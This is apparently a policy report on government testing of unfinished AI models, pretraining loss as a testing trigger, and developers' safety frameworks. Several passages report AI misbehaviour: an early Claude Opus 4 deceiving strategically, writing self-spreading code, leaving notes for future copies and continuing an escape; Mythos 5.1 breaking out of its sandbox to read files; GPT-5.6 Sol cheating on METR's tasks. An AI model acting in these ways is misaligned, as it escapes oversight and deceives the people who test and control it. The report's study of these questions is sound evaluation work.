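Q is the share of correct answers, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The researchers fit A, B, α and β separately for each test. N stays fixed during a single run, so only the second term shrinks. If the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.6 at the example lab's checkpoint, the model answers about 41% of the questions correctly. With a β of 0.3, the second term falls to 0.39 by the end of pretraining, after about 35 trillion tokens, and the score rises to 50%.

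This forecast assumes that the data mixture stays the same, but it often changes. The Apple experiments also ended at about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/250 of the EU threshold. When fitting the simpler formula, the researchers left out scores within five points of random guessing, so their results would have provided little information about a skill that was only just appearing.

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to account for post-training. They collected scores for several thousand models and estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. For models pretrained with 10^24 operations, that score was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. It stayed nearly the same over time on four of the six tests, but in mathematics it kept rising as methods improved. Among models with only pretraining, those with more compute often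 scored lower than those with less. When a checkpoint scores poorly, testers should therefore give considerable weight to how much compute went into it.

The margin can be very large. In the bug-fixing study, the model's score tripled from 10% at one checkpoint by the end of pretraining. Post-training multiplied the scores of the Qwen and Xiaomi models by about 1.4 and 2, respectively. If gains of both kinds applied to one model, a checkpoint that fixed 10% of bugs would become a finished model that fixed 44% to 60%. These factors come from different models and test conditions, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests that a threshold set for a finished model is much too high for a checkpoint.

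### What outsiders have found in early versions

Outsiders have tested unfinished models for several years, always with the developer's consent. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4o in 2024, ten of its outside testers started by testing an early checkpoint in single exchanges rather than long conversations. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, including versions that were not public, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Their findings led the company to change its defences.

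The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined an early version and found that it deceived strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic.

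Anthropic had seen similar behaviour and attributed most of it to the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a flaw that Anthropic later reduced. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic concluded from its own tests of similar situations that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. But it had no results for the final model on Apollo's tests, so the only direct comparison between the two versions is the developer's own.

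Even so, the case shows how much a model's behaviour can change after an early test. In other tests, early versions of Opus 4 claimed all sorts of goals, including ending human civilisation, while the final version usually stated only harmless ones. Other behaviour lasted. When told in a test scenario that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, the model would usually continue the escape. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added a specific remedy only very late, so the released model still largely had this tendency. An early test can reveal a problem in time to fix it, but it cannot show how the finished model will behave.

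Finished models with similar abilities can also behave differently. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested two OpenAI models on weapons-related chemistry. Both scored well on knowledge of the subject (70–75%), but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Post-training that teaches a model to refuse may leave its knowledge in place, so early tests are useful for measuring knowledge but not refusals.

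*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measured safety immediately after pretraining, again after instruction training, and then after harmless further training on mathematics, rather than assuming that a result from one stage would hold at the next.

Even a test run shortly before release can lose its value if the system changes afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 after OpenAI changed its defences. Readers may also be unable to tell which version a published result describes. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that OpenAI's long report on GPT-5 names the tested models only by family, while customers use dated versions. If developers gave every tested checkpoint a permanent identifier, outsiders could at least match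 results to models.

### Early warning, false reassurance and delay

The case of Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of an early warning. Signs during its training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April and restricted it to selected partners because of its hacking ability. A government told of the same signs would have had more than a month to prepare before the announcement.

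Anthropic had the weights, a version without safeguards and staff who knew the model well, yet it reported finding mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. An outside team with a half-trained checkpoint would be more likely to miss something. A government should therefore act on a checkpoint that shows a dangerous ability, but should never treat a low score as clearance. Otherwise, a developer could obtain a reassuring result by scheduling the test before the data or reinforcement learning that would bring out the ability.

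Training also continues while testers work. If the example lab starts on day 14.5 and needs a couple of days to prepare the copy and two weeks to test it, the results arrive around day 30. By then the main run has used about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice as many as the checkpoint. Pausing the run for those two weeks would avoid this, but would leave about $13 million of chip time unused. Pausing for every checkpoint is hard to justify, though it would be reasonable after a quick test found something alarming.

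Early access could also improve the final test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's 2026 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that outside testers get only days to test a model. If they had already set up their tools on a checkpoint, they could spend those days running tests on the finished model.

### Weights, remote access and reported results

Testers who hold the weights can do the most. They can fine-tune the model, average checkpoints, inspect the model's internal workings and keep their questions secret from the developer. A government can afford to run the model. If the example model has a trillion parameters in total, its weights would take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each and fit in the memory of a few dozen chips. Lowering the learning rate would require the developer's training data, so the developer should do this before handing over the weights.

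Giving a government laboratory a copy of a checkpoint creates another opportunity for theft, and a half-trained model with few safeguards may be especially attractive to thieves. OpenAI responded to Astra's hacking ability by encrypting its checkpoints and tightening access to them, and a government laboratory would need protection at least as strong. The model itself can also exploit weaknesses in the laboratory's defences. During an outside partner's tests, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

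With remote access, the developer keeps the weights and testers send the model tasks over a network. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. This is enough for most capability tests, and a developer could provide the same access for an earlier checkpoint. Testers would also need permission to fine-tune the model and see answer probabilities.

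METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evaluation did not produce a clear result. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, and METR warned readers not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight. If the law required testing, a government could set its own terms on publication.

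In remote testing, the tester must rely on the developer to supply the right model and not to study the questions. But it costs the tester little, especially if the developer also pays for the computation. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but uses access and computing credits that developers provide. CAISI could afford many more tests on those terms than if it had to run every model itself.

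The third option is for developers to run the tests and report the results. This option carries the least security risk and could cover every checkpoint, but the developer chooses the prompts, how much effort to put in and often the tests themselves. Low scores therefore deserve less trust than high scores, which are credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that would bring it more duties. A government could accept reports for routine checkpoints, use remote access to repeat a random sample of the tests, and ask for the weights only when it suspects a remote test has missed something serious.

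## Pretraining loss as a trigger

Testing a checkpoint properly takes days or weeks, so a government needs an easily measured signal of when to test. The number of operations used in training is easy to obtain, but it becomes a less reliable signal as methods improve, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26. Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It falls when developers add compute or find better methods. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to set shared safety limits.

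### How engineers measure loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An engineer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The engineer repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

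log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss, or just loss. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 90%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.73. A perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, here about 2.07, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

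The training program computes the loss at every step, because training works by reducing it. For a fairer measure, engineers use held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that the model cannot have memorised it. Running the example lab's model over 10 million held-out tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, or half a second on the whole cluster. A developer can therefore measure the loss of any saved checkpoint, without post-training, prompts or dangerous questions.

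### OpenAI's curve and Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The measurements, made on held-out text from OpenAI's own code, cover 13 released models since GPT-3.5 and one internal model. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had a similar score, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Later models scored below 0.8, where Pachocki thinks transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear.

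A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because the tokens it expects take few bits to store. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, and that the measure will stay useful however much of the research AI does. Extrapolating from the curve, he expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. When a model's log-perplexity is 0.69, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct next tokens is 50%. He does not know what the new abilities will be, and warns that current tests may not cover them. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at noticing when someone is testing them.

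Pachocki asks developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack their safety cases. He also asks developers to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

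This proposal is for developers and gives governments no role. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected it to the September accord, in which companies had agreed to develop safety standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. But Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a model had reached a limit, or whether monitoring had improved enough to go beyond it.

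### Turning the limit into a test

A government could use the same measure to trigger tests instead of to stop runs. For example, it could require developers to give notice of any run they expect to end with a loss below 0.70, and to provide access to a checkpoint each time the loss falls another 0.02 below that of the best model already tested. Developers can estimate the final loss from smaller runs, so they could give notice before training starts.

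Suppose the example lab's loss follows this curve, where T is the number of tokens the model has read, in trillions:

log-perplexity = 0.57 + 0.36 / T^0.3

The lab processes about 0.58 trillion tokens a day.

| Day of the run | Log-perplexity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| 8 | 0.80 | |
| 15 | 0.76 | Best model already tested, in this example |
| 21 | 0.74 | First test due |
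| 32 | 0.72 | Second test due |
| 52 | 0.70 | Third test due |
| 60 | 0.69 | Pretraining ends |

The loss falls quickly at first, so the rule has to ignore levels that earlier models reached. If each test takes two days to prepare and two weeks to run, the results arrive around days 37, 48 and 68. The second test is due before the first has finished, and the third test's results arrive eight days after pretraining ends. Testers could run a short automated check at every step and save the full assessment for a loss of 0.70.

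The rule would also have to specify how the developer measures loss. Lowering the learning rate reduces loss, by about 2.45% in the diffusion models mentioned earlier. If the example lab's model improved as much, a copy finished this way would reach 0.70 on day 34, while the main run would not reach it until day 52. A developer that reported only the main run could truthfully say that the run had not crossed the threshold, even though the developer could produce a model below the threshold within days.

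Crossing a loss threshold would only trigger a test, so a badly placed threshold would do less harm than under Pachocki's limits. If the government set it too high, testers would waste some time on a harmless model. With a limit, the same mistake might force the developer to stop a training run worth tens of millions of dollars.

### How often tests would come due

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results by release date, leaving out the internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

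At the earlier rate, new models would have crossed a 0.02 step about every 11 months. At the later rate, they cross one about every 47 days. If five companies each moved at that pace, government testers would have about 39 tests to run in a year, nearly as many as CAISI had completed in total by May 2026. Unlike fixed test dates, the trigger would make testing more frequent as the technology sped up, but an agency could not plan its staffing around it.

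The faster rate may not last. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing capacity it had not been able to use well before. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it is right, the steps should come further apart once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

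Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser cuts code into longer pieces, each token is harder to predict. An uncorrected curve would then make GPT-4o look worse than it was, and the flat stretch before 2026 would be partly due to the tokeniser change. A government should settle these questions before basing a legal duty on differences of 0.02.

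### Comparing models with different tokenisers

Companies use different tokenisers, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 16,000 bytes of code equally well. (One byte holds one ordinary letter or symbol.)

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3.2 |
| Tokens in the text | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.70 | 0.56 |
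| Total for the text | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Bits per byte | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second model seems much better only because its total is spread over more tokens. Dividing by the length of the text removes the difference:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the result into bits. With four bytes per token, Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 becomes about 0.245 to 0.252 bits per byte.

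Real tokenisers can differ by more than this. The software company Playcode ran a 2,888-character file through several of them. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* reports 681 tokens for GPT-5 models and 1,178 for the newest Claude tokeniser. A model that scored 0.70 on this file with OpenAI's tokeniser would score about 0.40 with Anthropic's if it predicted the file equally well. That difference is larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5's score to 0.76.

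A limit on per-token loss would therefore stop Anthropic long before OpenAI, a problem Davidmanheim (2026) raised in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Defenders of the proposal replied that it was not yet a specific rule and that the correction was easy. Converting loss to bits per byte is easy, but it does not correct for differences in the text itself. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall but not how low they are.

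Loss on held-out code is also an imperfect measure of a model's abilities in other subjects. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data, among other things, to improve pretraining. A developer that increased that share could lower a model's loss on held-out code without making the model better at biology.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. A government testing body could do this itself by writing or buying new code and prose, keeping them secret, and asking for the probabilities a checkpoint assigns to them. Officials would then have their own measurement of the loss within hours. They would still depend on the developer to supply the right checkpoint, and would need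 to keep the text from leaking into later training data.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

The most serious weakness of loss as a trigger is that it measures only pretraining. Kaplan responded to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He praised loss as a research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses what reinforcement learning adds, developers can change the number through how they train or evaluate a model, and a cap could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

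oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of overall capability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002, a tenth of the step in the example rule. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but a lower index than o1 or o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

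OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, which attributes 18 months of the company's progress to post-training alone. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. On METR's fitted line, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by only about 0.04 between April 2024 and February 2026. Two tests in those 22 months would have been far too few.

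Since early 2026, the mismatch has gone the other way. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster, but two capability indices show no matching change in trend. In a lightly reviewed note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use the many tokens they write (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss is measured one token at a time, whereas a model solving a problem can reason over thousands. This is still only a hypothesis, but it is another reason not to treat loss as a direct measure of what a finished model can do.

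Kaplan would jointly track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants monitoring and AI's share of research to get as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

The simplest fix is to add a second trigger that covers changes after pretraining. A rule could require a test whenever loss falls by 0.02 or the capability index rises by 5 points. Under this rule, the index's rise between GPT-4o and o3 would have triggered four tests. But models soon master the benchmarks behind such an index, and the developer can calculate it only after at least some post-training, so loss would still give the earlier warning.

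### How a developer could game the measure

A developer that wanted to avoid triggering a limit or a testing rule would try to make its model's loss look higher than it should be. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model avoids the letter Z altogether, and its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would notice this at once, but they might miss a subtler version. To raise log-perplexity by 0.02, a model only has to give one token in 500 a probability about 22,000 times too low. If those tokens were rare and unimportant, the model would be nearly as useful as before.

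Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Even then, auditors would sometimes find it hard to identify cheating. A company might have good reasons to change its tokeniser or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the score.

In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately raising loss on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought loss was harder to game than most other measures. Keeping the test text secret would help, because a developer that doesn't know which tokens will be scored has to damage the model more widely. Developers also have less to gain from cheating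 if a low loss leads to a test than if it stops their work.

### What a given loss means for danger

Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted where the abilities marked on OpenAI's curve would fall. Krajewski and colleagues noted that forecasting scores on specific tasks from loss also has a reputation for being unreliable. Officials therefore cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether they need biologists or hacking experts. They would need a broad set of tests, including some for abilities that no earlier model had.

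Pachocki himself lists this distance from practical evaluations as a problem, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, progress outside pretraining and an unknown floor. The floor is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. In the example lab's curve the floor is 0.57, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes about 15% of the avoidable loss. If the true floor were 0.65, the same fall would remove 40%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore represent larger and larger improvements as loss falls, so a government might need to test at smaller loss intervals.

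Larsen and colleagues are less worried about either problem, because they already want companies to slow down and don't need a precise danger point to justify it. But a testing agency has to choose where to spend a limited budget, and a weak link between loss and danger means that some of its tests will find nothing new.

### Unused algorithmic progress

If companies stop training better models but keep looking for better methods, they accumulate unused improvements, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Someone could steal the methods, or a company could drop its commitment and quickly make up the lost progress. For this reason, Stein-Perlman considers restricting the creation of capable models a bad way to slow AI. He prefers capping compute or making companies wait before they use new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume training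 better models.

Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A company that moves computing power away from AI research can move it back, and a model held back from use still exists. They argue that a delay is worthwhile unless faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They support Pachocki's proposal on balance, although they think pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would like the proposal much better if it also limited research into more efficient pretraining.

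A trigger that only starts a test creates less overhang, because training continues. But a developer can still save up improvements between large runs and apply them together, as gw thinks OpenAI did in early 2026. The developer's next model might then cross several steps within a few weeks, before testers finish with the first. Officials would get more warning if developers also reported the loss of their trial runs, since better methods often show up in those runs before the company commits its main cluster.

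## Capability milestones in developers' safety policies

A capability milestone, unlike a level of pretraining loss, is defined by a particular danger. A developer describes a harmful ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Developers publish these promises in safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies.

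The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic matter most for government testing, because these three companies make the strongest public models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework, and by November it also required a review before staff could use a new model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

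### What the three companies look for

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help to a novice in making a known weapon. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one with no human involved | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons; for novel ones, whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise |
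| Cyberattack | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate category in the August 2026 risk report |
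| Automated AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Acceleration: use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles with AI as a substantial cause |

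Google DeepMind also has lower "tracked" levels, which it introduced in April. One covers help with weapons that could do significant but not severe harm.

OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach a milestone even if other models already have. The EU's standard for high-impact capabilities instead rises as the best models improve. A fixed baseline makes more sense for a weapon that stays dangerous however many models can help build it.

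The wording leaves much to judgement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not quantify "meaningful" help to a novice. For AI research, Anthropic uses a factor of two, while Google DeepMind writes "substantially accelerating". FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's published card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's AI research levels as not reached. Anthropic has since announced that it met its own threshold. The two companies may be progressing at different speeds or only using different definitions.

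The table shows no hacking milestone for Anthropic, which is surprising because the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April over its hacking ability. A company can evidently hold back a model because of an ability that has no milestone in its policy. A government that relied only on the published milestones would have missed that case.

### How they test for a milestone

OpenAI tests in two steps. It first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and compares the scores with levels set in advance. For biological weapons, these tests cover five stages from the idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix problems in laboratory work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then accept the results or ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. The group then makes a recommendation,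 and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level, which should trigger an alert if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The company fully assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it to outsiders. For later versions, it examines checkpoints at the end of each post-training run for large gains in ability, and repeats the full assessment if the gains could undermine its earlier conclusions.

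Milestones for automated AI research need different evidence from milestones for misuse. Google DeepMind points out that a terrorist may work harder to get biological help from a model than its testers did, so tests for misuse have to be cautious. It does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research, so it can also look at how fast its own research is going. Anthropic now relies on that kind of evidence because its models score close to the maximum on its best tests of research tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

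### What a company does when a model reaches one

Most of the promised safeguards begin at release, but some begin earlier. Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated High for biology needs tight security during development and protection against misuse before outsiders get access. A model rated High for hacking also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, because a model that can defeat sandboxes and monitoring could undermine every other precaution. A High rating for AI research requires only tighter security. A Critical rating in any of the three areas requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

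Google DeepMind requires protection against misuse only for external release, because it thinks background checks and access limits are enough to deal with misuse by staff. For AI research, it also reviews "high-risk" internal use. Neither rule covers further training. Its security recommendations use a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends slightly more than the second level for models that help with weapons or hacking, the third for models that speed up AI research, and the fourth for models that automate it. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt the fourth level.

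The safeguards required at a milestone may not work. Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, programs that screen for requests about weapons. In August it disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in this screening for eleven months, and it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Google DeepMind comes closest to promising to inform a government. It "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, so it would have nothing to report if it considered its safeguards adequate. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases and to seek outside testing when it thinks a release warrants it, but its transparency commitments don't include notifying officials. Anthropic publishes risk reports, some with outside reviews, which officials can read at the same time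 as the public.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

In August 2026, a capability milestone led OpenAI to promise government testing of a model before its launch. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the unreleased model Astra had shown large gains in programming and hacking over a few days of internal tests. The night before publication, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

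By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It monitored all use of Astra with tools. Across its research, such monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

OpenAI acted because it could not rule the ability out, a standard that gives much earlier warning than requiring proof. But some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new controls. OpenAI could defend this by arguing that it had not confirmed the Critical level, or that the new controls were the safeguards its framework required. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had yet to specify how it would respond to Critical models, so outsiders could not judge whether it had followed its own policy.

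### From fourfold steps to regular reports

A company has to test often enough to notice when a model reaches a milestone. Anthropic once tied its testing schedule to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a new full assessment when effective compute had increased fourfold since the last one. The company also tested at fixed intervals to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

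The time between fourfold steps depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months between tests = 12 × ln 4 / ln (yearly growth in effective compute)

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and quadruples every 5.2 months. At the older estimate of efficiency gains, about 2.5-fold a year, it would quadruple every 7.2 months, and with no efficiency gains it would take a year.

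Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also included a sixfold buffer. A model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the danger level even with six times the effective compute. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes 6.8 months, so the next test would come about a month and a half before the buffer ran out.

These intervals are averages, and the steps bunch together during large training runs. Suppose the example lab's finished model has 24 times the effective compute of last year's. The run passes the first fourfold step on day 15 and the second on day 60, and the lab may not pass another until its next large run. Testers on a six-month schedule could finish a round the day before training began and not return until three months after it ended.

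The early schedule was hard to keep. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic completed one round of tests three days after a three-month limit, and some tests left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing.

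Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite in February 2026, moved the emphasis to risk reports covering all of its deployed models. Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months, in addition to the system card, a long report on the individual model, that it publishes with each release. Outsiders can see immediately if a risk report is late, but they could never check a count of effective compute. When progress speeds up, however, models change more between reports.

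### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's policy offers two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress across models, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of normal progress in one year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out further conditions for the second way. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling.

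Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold. It wrote in February that doing so for Claude Opus 4.6 had required more subjective judgements than it would like. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion on automated research. METR objected, among other things, to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

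By August the estimate was close to the threshold. In the public version of its next risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but wrote in the private version that it was "plausible" that the speedup had exceeded two.

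The rest of the story comes mostly from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The new model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
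| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

Anthropic explained that it based the last determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. As Zinner notes, the statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

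Letting expectations count makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so officials would have had to read an amended share prospectus to learn whether the company had met one of its main safety thresholds.

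Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes a plan to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from staff and the models. Anthropic also plans security research and systematic tests of alignment. Development can continue in the meantime, although Anthropic reserves the right to pause whenever it sees fit. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

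### METR's assessment of the acceleration

METR had studied the same question inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

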